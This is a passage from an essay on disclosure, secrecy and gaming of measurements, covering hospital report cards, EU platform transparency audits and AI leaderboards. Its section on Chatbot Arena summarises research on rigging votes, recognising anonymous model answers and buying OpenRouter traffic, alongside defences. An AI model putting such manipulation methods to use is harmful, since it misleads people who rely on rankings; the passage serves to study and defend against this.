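Frankel and Kartik's related paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), gives some support to secrecy. It shows that letting more people see a signal can make it less informative for those who already had it. But this needn't happen in practice. *Stakes and Signals* examines a Brazilian exam that some students took for school accountability and similar students took for admission to top universities. When admission was at stake, the score gap between rich and poor students widened, probably because rich students prepared more, but the scores better predicted how students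 did at university.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make a more direct case for vagueness. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. Instead, the employer can announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks.

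The employer has to pay the worker more to make up for the risk that this uncertainty creates. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows as much as the worker about which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to spread effort across the tasks, or if the employer doesn't need effort to be very balanced between them. AI companies with billions to spend may well not be risk-averse enough to spread their effort.

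Even in this model, the worker knows what both tasks are and what both formulas look like, so the model doesn't support hiding that information. The arrangement resembles an exam with a published syllabus and unseen questions, a comparison two British researchers made when they proposed more randomness in hospital assessments.

### What surgeons did when states published death rates

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the states' analysts did. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning away patients whose records understated how sick they were.

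*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, measuring illness by the previous year's hospital stays and spending. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to patients in other states, but heart attack patients did not. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little chance to choose which of these patients they admit. The difference between the two groups therefore makes it unlikely that the states' populations had simply become healthier.

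Healthier patients had more bypasses and benefited slightly. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant rise among these patients in only one of two versions of the analysis. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

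Only two states had such report cards, so something else specific to those states could have contributed. But the harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers compared the two states only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland.

Hiding the formula for adjusting the death rates would have done little to prevent this, because every surgeon knows that sicker patients die more often. Keeping the results private might have prevented it. But Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012) cites two studies as evidence that surgeons select patients when report cards are public, and that quality improves only when they are public. Keeping the results private would therefore prevent the improvement in quality as well as the patient selection.

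Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they covered only patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues could detect the gaming because they also had records of patients who might have had surgery but didn't. Disclosing more about the patients missing from the death rates would have exposed the gaming sooner.

### Why hidden rules often fail

People try to learn hidden rules, and some have better sources than others. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how wrong guesses can hurt the organisation that keeps the secret. Suppose a bank expects applicants to inflate their credit scores, so it sets a high threshold of 700 but doesn't announce it. Applicants compare notes and conclude that the threshold is 690. Few of them would naturally score between 690 and 700, but everyone who inflates their score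 to qualify stops at 690. The bank therefore rejects them all, including people who would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's errors the "price of opacity". It can be negative, since applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the bank's, but in experiments on real loan requests it was often large. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to exchange information with.

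Large AI companies have the best connections. Singh and colleagues found that Meta, for example, tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena while academic labs tested none. Meta was able to use the rules even though they were vague, and the vagueness mainly made it harder for others to notice.

Publishing a rule can even improve what it measures. Wang and colleagues model an employer who judges applicants partly on training, which makes them more productive, and partly on a trait that merely tends to go with talent. If the employer publishes its formula, less talented applicants copy that trait, so it no longer helps the employer identify talent. Talented applicants then have to invest in training to stand out, and the employer may end up with better workers. This depends on training being valuable enough, and applicants are often worse off because they pay for it. Similarly, if every company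 on a leaderboard learned that voters like bold text and started using it, they would have to compete on the quality of their answers.

### How few votes can change a leaderboard

In January 2025 two research teams estimated how many fake votes it would take to change Chatbot Arena's ranking. They worked on copies of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes that the site had published, so they didn't affect the live one.

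*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, assumed that the site had no defences and that the attacker could recognise a chosen model's anonymous answers 95% of the time, a rate the researchers had shown to be realistic. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. According to the paper, moving a leading model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight such moves in its results took 1,236 and 3,125.

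The attacker would also have to wait for the chosen model to appear, so casting those 3,127 votes would have taken about 206,000 comparisons. A site would almost certainly notice that many comparisons if they came from a few accounts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers needn't wait for the model they want to promote to appear in a matchup. The Bradley–Terry formula connects all the scores, so a vote between two other models can also change the chosen model's score. They report that hundreds of fake votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000, the chosen models typically rose about 10 places, though most of them were far from the top.

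Min and colleagues also tested how much access to past votes helps an attacker. In a simulation with 25 models, attackers who had every past vote raised a model by about five places on average, while those who saw only the public scores raised it by about three. In the full-sized simulations, the difference was usually a place or less, and attackers who saw only the scores sometimes did better. Withholding the votes would therefore have made attacks somewhat less effective at best, and a leaderboard has to publish its scores.

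The most effective defences made each vote or account more expensive. The Google and university researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. Logins, limits on votes per account and tests to keep out bots would all raise that cost. The site already had some of these and was adding others. Its operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking, but a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

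Detecting suspicious voters worked less well. Software could identify attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would help expose these attackers, since they would copy its errors. But it would also mislead everyone else, and even small errors could change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where models are only a few points apart.

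Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores. Even with the strictest version of this filter, their best attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter would also remove honest votes for a weaker model that had given a better answer, so it could make the existing ranking harder to change even when that ranking was wrong.

A few votes can matter even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their software estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores to confirm whether the leader changes.

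| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change first place | Total votes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it would have taken first place from another version of GPT-4. These votes are a worst case, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Rankings outside AI can be sensitive too. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of American professional teams. MT-bench's ranking was much less sensitive to removing votes, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compared only six models, so the gaps between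 them may have been larger.

A lead that depends on two votes is effectively a tie, and presenting it as one avoids misleading readers and gives cheats less to gain. Anyone with the vote data can check whether a lead is this fragile, which took Huang and colleagues under three minutes on a personal computer. Keeping the votes secret would have prevented that check, but attackers would still have had the public scores they need.

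### What a place in a usage ranking costs

Usage rankings are easier to price. In OpenRouter's October 2026 snapshot, GLM 5.3 was in tenth place with 5.19 trillion tokens in a week. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, buying that much traffic would cost

5,190,000 × $0.10 = $519,000

A model that already had 4 trillion tokens of real use would need only another 1.19 trillion, which would cost about $119,000. A company buying traffic for its own model would get its money back, minus OpenRouter's fee and the cost of running the model. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but one could plausibly benefit, because the rankings make headlines, such as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026).

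Growth in traffic makes a high rank more expensive to buy. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the leading model processed 652 billion tokens in the first week of December 2025, which would have cost about $65,000 at the same price. By October, that volume was far too small to reach the top ten. But EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price of a paid token fell by 83% between early January and mid-November. Artificial traffic might also be harder to spot now, because automated agents accounted for 79% of tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier.

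If a model is free, the customer pays nothing instead of the $519,000, and the provider pays only to run it. Two of the top ten models in that October week were free versions, ranked fourth and eighth. An outsider therefore needs to know what share of a model's tokens somebody paid for, and preferably how much of that paid share came from accounts connected to the model's maker.

Publishing the paid share of tokens and the concentration of customers would make a place in OpenRouter's ranking more expensive to buy, because a company would have to spend money and spread it over many accounts to make its traffic look like ordinary demand. Hiding the ranking rule would not raise the price, because OpenRouter's use of token counts is already public.

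### What to publish and what to hold back

Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown. They ask how closely a measure follows what it is supposed to capture, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to wrong decisions. The answers differ for each part of a signal, so a publisher can disclose some parts and withhold others.

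| Information | How it could help a manipulator | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Little, if the rule is simple or insiders already know it | Publish it in full, with dated changes |
| Make-up of the sources | Little, since faking a broad mix of sources is expensive | Publish it regularly |
| Raw records | Some, by making attacks more precise | Publish a sample after a delay, without personal data |
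| Abuse filters | A lot, if they reveal what triggers a filter | Publish each filter's purpose and effect, but not its exact thresholds |

The same division works for the feedback that trains chatbots. One user's ratings can change how a model behaves for everyone, so a developer should publish the limit on how much any one user can contribute, but it can keep its methods for detecting malicious ratings private.

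It makes sense to delay publishing raw records, because attackers need current information and researchers can usually wait. But the delay has to be short. The most-used model in OpenRouter's October snapshot had launched only that month, so after a year, outsiders would be checking a ranking that nobody used any more. A month or two seems reasonable for votes. Some information, such as the number of private variants behind a new score, should be published with the score because readers need it then. LMArena's 2025 plan to label some scores "provisional" was better than withholding them, since readers would get the score and the warning together.

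Random checks have the advantage of working even if everyone knows about them. Suppose a leaderboard counts at most 30 votes from each account. An attacker who needs 3,127 votes must then use at least 105 accounts. If staff examine a random 2% of all accounts, the chance that they will pick at least one of the attacker's is

1 − 0.98^105 = 88%

Knowing both the limit and the 2% doesn't let the attacker avoid the check. But if staff recognise only half of the fake accounts they check, the chance of catching the attacker falls to about 65%. States could have checked hospitals in a similar way by reviewing a random sample of patients whom surgeons had turned down.

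A publisher that keeps its filters secret should at least reveal how much they remove. If a leaderboard discarded 2% of one company's votes and 15% of another's, outsiders would want to know whether the cause was cheating or a badly designed filter. But detailed figures could help attackers. Someone who cast 1,000 fake votes for a model and then read that the site had removed none of that model's votes would know the attack had worked. The site could publish overall totals every month and the figures for each model a few months later, rounded to the nearest percentage point. It could also let an independent auditor see the exact thresholds and test them on a sample of discarded votes, including some that honest visitors probably cast.

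## What mandatory reports and audits have shown

Social media companies have had to publish figures about their own conduct since 2018, first in Germany and then across the European Union. Their reports help show whether a legal duty makes such figures accurate, and whether auditors notice when they aren't.

### Germany's fine on Facebook

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report under the Network Enforcement Act, a law against hate speech and other illegal posts. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) explains that the law required large social networks to report every six months on the complaints they received about illegal content. Facebook's first report, for January to June 2018, listed strikingly few complaints.

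| | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,704 | 215,000 | 265,000 |
| Posts deleted | 362 | 58,000 | 29,000 |
| Deletions as a share of complaints | 21% | 27% | 11% |

Facebook's figure of 1,704 counts posts, about which it received 886 complaints. DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) says the YouTube and Twitter figures cover the full year, but the German press was already comparing them with Facebook's that summer. Neither detail comes close to explaining the gap, because half of YouTube's figure would still be 63 times Facebook's.

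The main reason was where Facebook put its complaint form. YouTube and Twitter let users file a legal complaint directly from a post, through the same menu they used for other problems. Facebook put its form in its Help Center, so most people who saw an illegal post used the ordinary "report" option, and Facebook left those reports out of its total. The Federal Office of Justice called the form "too hidden" and decided that a company with several complaint channels must make them clear to users and count the complaints from all of them. According to *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (Drabiniok, 2019), the fine also covered gaps in what Facebook disclosed about its complaint procedures and its feedback to complainants.

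Comparing totals across companies revealed the problem. The rates alone would have made Facebook look typical, because the share of posts it deleted fell between YouTube's and Twitter's.

Facebook replied that its report complied with the law and that the law lacked clarity. It had a point, since many ordinary reports concern posts that break Facebook's rules but not German law, and adding them all would have made the total too high. The Federal Office of Justice didn't estimate how many complaints were missing, and assumed only that the number was "considerable". But Facebook could have published both totals and explained the difference, so that readers knew the smaller one counted only complaints made through a form few people found.

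Facebook planned to appeal. According to figures published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the Federal Office of Justice had opened about 1,440 cases under the law by the end of May 2020 and imposed a single fine, presumably Facebook's, which was still not final. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) puts Facebook's fine at €9 million, but it cites a 2019 news report, and the accounts from that year agree that the office imposed €2 million. Facebook may eventually have paid a different amount.

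The law also gave companies a reason to make complaining difficult, because a network with 100 or fewer complaints a year didn't have to report. Instagram was exempt on these grounds. A company could avoid reporting by hiding its complaint form well enough. The Federal Office of Justice also didn't know how many networks the law covered, because the law didn't require it to find out. Even if every report had been accurate, it would have been unclear how much of the industry their total covered.

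### Reports, a database and audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act creates several records of the same decisions, so in principle people can check one against another.

Companies publish the totals in transparency reports, which cover government orders, complaints, and the posts and accounts they restricted on their own initiative. Most online services report once a year. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU report twice a year and must add details such as how many moderators they have for each EU language and how accurate their moderation is.

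When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a reason and send a copy to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry uses standard categories for the type of violation, the action taken and whether software detected the problem. The database opened in September 2023, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that it had over nine billion entries. The paper also gives an example of how the database could be used to check a platform's own reports. If a platform reports that it removed 10,000 pieces of hate speech and that software detected 80% of them, anyone should be able to search the database and find about 8,000 matching entries.

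Very large services must also have an independent audit every year. The auditor must judge whether the service met each of its obligations, including whether its transparency reports are free from "material" errors and omissions. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will fix the problems, or why it prefers a different remedy from the auditor's.

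The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the service complies. This requires enough evidence to say that the information is correct. Under the weaker "limited assurance", an auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error, which could be because the auditor did little checking.

But the rules don't define a material error or say how auditors should look for one, so one firm could dismiss a 5% error that another would report. During the consultation on the rules, large audit firms warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make findings harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. The Commission kept the rules flexible so that good practice could develop.

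The company also chooses and pays its auditor, though the auditor can't have sold it other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than 10 years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Smaller platforms have to submit reports and database entries but don't have to be audited.

### Why Instagram's categories don't add up

Sekwenz and colleagues checked Instagram's first four transparency reports under the Act, published between 2023 and 2025. Each report gives a total for the content Instagram removed and breaks it down by the policy it violated, such as the rules on nudity or hate speech, but the categories don't add up to the total in any of the four reports.

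| Report | Total removed | Sum of the listed categories | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 million | 4.9 million | 71.4 million | 94% |
| 2 | 37.0 million | 35.7 million | 1.4 million | 4% |
| 3 | 12.1 million | 10.9 million | 1.3 million | 10% |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 6.7 million | 0.1 million | 1% |

(For the fourth report, the study's text gives a gap of 147,746, but the categories in its own table leave 92,702. Readers can catch the slip because the study prints every category.)

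Instagram labelled its total as "including other violations", so it wasn't claiming that the listed categories covered everything. Most of the 71.4 million removals missing from those categories were probably spam. The first report had no category for spam. The second report added one, and it contained 80% of everything Instagram removed.

The figures on automation support the same conclusion. In the first report, 85% of the removals in the listed categories were automated. For the removals missing from those categories, the share works out at 99.4%, which is much closer to the 99.98% that the second report gives for spam.

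The gap is therefore better evidence of an undefined category than of false figures. It was still a serious failure of disclosure, because anyone reading the first report when it came out could learn the type of content for only 6% of removals. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that the gaps contradict the EU's reporting templates, which require totals to equal the sum of their parts. But companies didn't have to use those templates until July 2025, after the period the four reports cover.

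Undefined categories also make trends hard to interpret. Total removals fell by 91% between the first and fourth reports. Spam accounted for 98% of the fall between the second and third, so the drop in the total doesn't necessarily mean that Instagram had become much cleaner or much more lenient. Between the third and fourth reports, removals of everything except spam halved, from 6.9 million to 3.5 million, and Instagram didn't explain why.

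Some categories changed too. The third report listed about 44,000 removals related to drugs and firearms. The fourth merged these into "restricted goods and services" and listed about 146,000 removals. The new category may cover more kinds of goods, but a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from the change in categories.

### Account terminations in two records

Sekwenz and colleagues also compared the account terminations in each report with the entries in the Commission's database for the same period.

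| Report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.51 million | 0.11 million | 99% lower |
| 2 | 15.36 million | 9.04 million | 41% lower |
| 3 | 17.99 million | 12.56 million | 30% lower |
| 4 | 18.46 million | 23.72 million | 28% higher |

The first comparison is meaningless because the database opened on 26 September 2023, only days before the period ended. The other three need an explanation.

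Instagram may have failed to send some of its decisions to the Commission. It may also have been counting different things, since its reports cover account "terminations" and its database entries cover account "restrictions", which could include temporary suspensions. Or the dates may differ. If Instagram closed an account in September and sent the entry in October, the termination would fall in one period in the report and possibly the next in the database.

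In the fourth period the database had 5.3 million more terminations than the report, so missing entries can't be the whole explanation. Late entries could produce this pattern. Combining the last three periods removes most of the effect of timing, but the reports still have 6.5 million more terminations than the database (51.8 million against 45.3 million). That is a gap of 12.5%, compared with 30% for the third report alone. The real gap could be larger if the database figure also includes suspensions.

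Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Instagram's reports contain only totals. An auditor with access to Instagram's internal log could do so with little work, by picking 1,000 of the 17.99 million terminations at random and searching for each one in the database. If 300 are missing, Instagram probably failed to send between 27% and 33% of these decisions. If those 300 instead appear with a later date or under another heading, the two records differ only in timing or terms.

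The auditor should also pick 1,000 entries from the database and look for them in the log. The first test finds terminations that Instagram never sent, but it can't find duplicates or entries for terminations that never happened.

The accounting firm EY, which audited Instagram in 2024, gave no verdict on whether Instagram had met its duty to send decisions to the database. The Commission was already investigating the matter.

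### The first 19 audits

Zornetta analysed the first audits under the Act, which 19 very large services published in late 2024. The auditors reached about 1,300 conclusions on individual obligations. They found the services fully compliant in 81% of cases, partly compliant in 7% and non-compliant in 3%. They gave no verdict in 4% because of a Commission investigation and in another 4% because they didn't have enough evidence.

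Only Wikipedia scored a perfect 77 out of 77. Even this score deserves some caution, because one of the 77 was the duty to follow the EU's reporting templates, which weren't yet in force.

Adding up Zornetta's results by auditor reveals a striking pattern.

| Auditor | Services | Conclusions | Non-compliant | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 648 | 4 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 268 | 22 | 55 |
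| KPMG | 3 | 229 | 4 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 83 | 9 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 |

(Zornetta credits EY with nine audits, but the companies listed as its clients have ten services between them, and the total comes to 19 only with the tenth.)

Deloitte's conclusions were negative or inconclusive 29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for EY. Deloitte may have been stricter, or its four clients, Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, may have kept worse records. Booking.com alone accounts for 47 of Deloitte's 77 negative or inconclusive results. There is no way to separate the two explanations, because each company chose its own auditor. A company that wants a clean report next year could use these figures to decide which auditor to hire.

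The audits found errors that no outsider could have found. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to Zalando's data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report. At Booking.com, it found mistakes in the reported number of government orders. LinkedIn's published totals looked ordinary, but the company had no list of the steps and systems behind them, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether they were right.

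Most auditors relied heavily on the companies' own processes and documents, and Zornetta found little evidence of independent testing. Some reliance is unavoidable, because only the company has the logs. The auditors interviewed staff and compared samples of published figures with internal data. But a figure can match the internal data even when that data is incomplete, as Facebook's count of German complaints probably did.

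Companies could also set the standard for their own audits. The Act requires platforms to send decisions to the database "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. YouTube had an operational benchmark of four days, and its auditor found that 14% of its entries missed it. If YouTube had chosen ten days, fewer entries would probably have missed the benchmark, even with the same delays. Publishing the distribution of delays would let readers apply whatever limit they thought reasonable.

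Few auditors systematically compared a company's transparency report with its entries in the database, although the database is public. Seven of the 17 services that had to submit entries didn't get a clean result on this duty. The auditors gave no verdict for Facebook and Instagram, and found specific faults at the other five. These included Booking.com adding the feature in stages until April 2024, a software bug that stopped some of Apple's entries for about a month, and LinkedIn's delay in including advertisements. Zalando sent some decisions weeks late, and its records listed transmission numbers that didn't exist in the database. Its auditor could only have discovered the nonexistent numbers by looking up individual records.

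### Where the audit of X went wrong

FTI Consulting's audit of X, formerly Twitter, found nine failures, including X's omission of error rates for automated moderation. It also recorded that X had refused a live discussion of its moderators' qualifications. But the audit cleared X on two points despite evidence to the contrary.

In one case, X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated moderation actions against violations of its terms of service, but X reported no use of automated means in any of its database entries. FTI nonetheless found X fully compliant with its duty to submit entries. Zornetta suggests that FTI checked whether X was submitting entries, not whether they were accurate or complete. X may have had an innocent explanation, such as a different definition of "automated", but the audit didn't address the discrepancy, which outside researchers found using only public data.

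The other was access for researchers. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings, but X had the right to contest those, so the contradiction didn't by itself prove FTI wrong. In December 2025, the Commission confirmed this breach along with two others and fined X €120 million.

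FTI's method may explain the mistake. A company can have a written process for granting access and still turn researchers away. An auditor could test this by asking researchers who had applied what happened, or by checking a random sample of applications to see how many succeeded and how long they took. Other auditors in the same position were more cautious. EY gave no verdict on 14 obligations each for Facebook and Instagram because the Commission was investigating them, and KPMG did the same for 19 obligations at AliExpress and six at TikTok. This avoids contradicting the regulator but leaves the public without an independent view on the most disputed questions.

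### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Every company in the EU's audits chooses its own auditor, so those audits can't show how much that choice matters. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the regulator to try a different system for two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, and plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors as before.

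For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant couldn't withhold payment or offer future business
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

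Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. That pattern is suspicious even without repeat measurements, and anyone could spot it in a list of individual readings, but not in a table that gave only the share of plants that passed.

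Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old reports were wrong because of the auditors' incentives, not a lack of skill or equipment.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. So better reports changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator knew. This would have been unlikely if the plants had expected the regulator to ignore the reports.

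Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without repeat checks, since an auditor with no incentive to favor a plant could still invent a reading to save effort. Emissions are also easier to audit than most figures about online services, because there is a legal limit, everyone agrees on the unit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether Instagram's removals add up, because nobody had defined the categories. Independent auditors would do less good under the Digital Services Act unless the Commission also settled the definitions.

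Even so, the EU could copy much of the design. The Commission already collects a yearly supervision fee from very large services, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Fully random assignment would be harder, because few firms have the expertise and the rules exclude any that recently sold the audited company other services. But the Commission could choose at random among the eligible firms. After a few years, it would become clear whether Deloitte was strict or its clients were less compliant.

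Repeat checks may be the easiest part to adopt. The Commission could pick a few audited obligations at random each year and have a second firm test them from scratch, without seeing the first firm's conclusions. If an auditor had judged 70 obligations compliant and been wrong about 7, a second firm that tested 10 of the 70 at random would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of those 7. Publishing how often the second firm disagreed would also give outsiders an error rate for the auditors, which they now lack.

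### Records held by somebody else

All of these checks are stronger when the second record comes from someone with no reason to protect the company. Instagram supplies both its transparency reports and its entries in the Commission's database, so a decision it never logged could be missing from both, and the two would still agree. An auditor could collect a few hundred notices from users whose accounts Instagram closed and check whether each closure appears in the database. This would test Instagram's log as well as what it copied from the log.

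The AI signals discussed earlier also have such second records. When Arena shows visitors an answer from a company's model, it often has to request that answer from the company, whose servers record the request. An auditor could check those records against Arena's list of comparisons for missing votes, after allowing for visitors who left without voting. OpenRouter's providers bill by the token, so an auditor could compare a month of their invoices with the totals in the ranking, plus the private traffic that OpenRouter leaves out. Invoices are especially useful because the provider loses money if the count is too low and OpenRouter does if it is too high.

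## What AI companies disclose by choice and by law

AI companies voluntarily publish most of what outsiders know about their systems, whereas the EU requires social media companies to publish figures on their moderation. A well-known argument in economics implies that voluntary disclosure should be enough.

### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose ten companies sell chatbots, one at each safety level from 1 to 10. Each company can prove its level for free, and buyers pay more for safer chatbots.

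Suppose ten companies rank from 1 to 10 in quality, with 10 the best. If they all keep quiet, buyers will assume that each one is average, at 5.5, so companies 6 to 10 gain by proving that they are better. Buyers then realise that the silent companies are 1 to 5, whose average is 3, so companies 4 and 5 disclose too. The average of those still silent falls to 2, which gives company 3 a reason to disclose, and then company 2. Even without a law requiring disclosure, only company 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst.

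The result depends on its assumptions. If proof costs each company the equivalent of 2 points, the process stops early and companies 1 to 5 stay silent. If proof is free but half of the buyers don't notice silence and still assume 5.5, companies 1 to 3 gain by staying silent and company 4 loses nothing. If buyers can't check claims, company 1 can say it is a 10.

### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

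Outsiders can check some claims, such as a model's price or whether anyone can download it, but they can't check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, because OpenAI hasn't published its detector's error rates. If a company with a worse record published a better figure, few people could tell.

The paperwork for disclosure costs companies little, but the legal consequences can cost far more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies four weeks, plus up to two more on request, to answer 100 questions about their main model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests could also help customers who later sue. A company that doesn't describe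 its training data may therefore only be trying to avoid legal risk.

The audience also has to know that there is something to disclose. A company that never searched its records for incidents has none to report, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that found incidents and didn't report them. In early 2025, few visitors to Chatbot Arena can have known that Meta had 26 other scores it could have published.

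Business customers seem to demand more disclosure than consumers do. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100, compared with about 30 for the seven that also have consumer apps. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks more questions. The sample is tiny, though, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

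### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index, which began in 2023, covers foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Its 2025 edition, the latest, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

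The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies scored lowest on some of the subjects that matter most for judging aggregate signals.

| Subject | Average share of indicators met | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight companies met none of the five indicators |
| Usage | 25% | No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model |
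| Sources of training data | 31% | Only IBM named its licensed sources |
| Monitoring after release, including incidents | 43% | Four companies met none of the seven indicators |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Every company published its list of permitted and prohibited uses |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects changes to the index. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. The 2025 edition also included four new companies, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell about 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 17.

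Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

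The spread of scores is hard to reconcile with the theory. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources used to build its model, including data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. If staying silent hurt companies, Midjourney and Mistral should have felt some pressure to disclose as IBM did. Wan and colleagues conclude that current disclosure practices mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

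The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. IBM told the researchers that its model cost about $10 million, and it would have earned the same point if the real figure were $20 million. A company can also earn a point without disclosing the answer, by saying it doesn't have the information and naming the business that does. This is fair to companies whose customers run the models themselves, but it still leaves readers without the information.

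### What happened when restaurants had to post grades

If companies won't disclose voluntarily, the law can make them. The classic evidence that this works comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

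The last finding did not hold up when Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so admissions there were likely to fall anyway. The same method also showed an apparent effect in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

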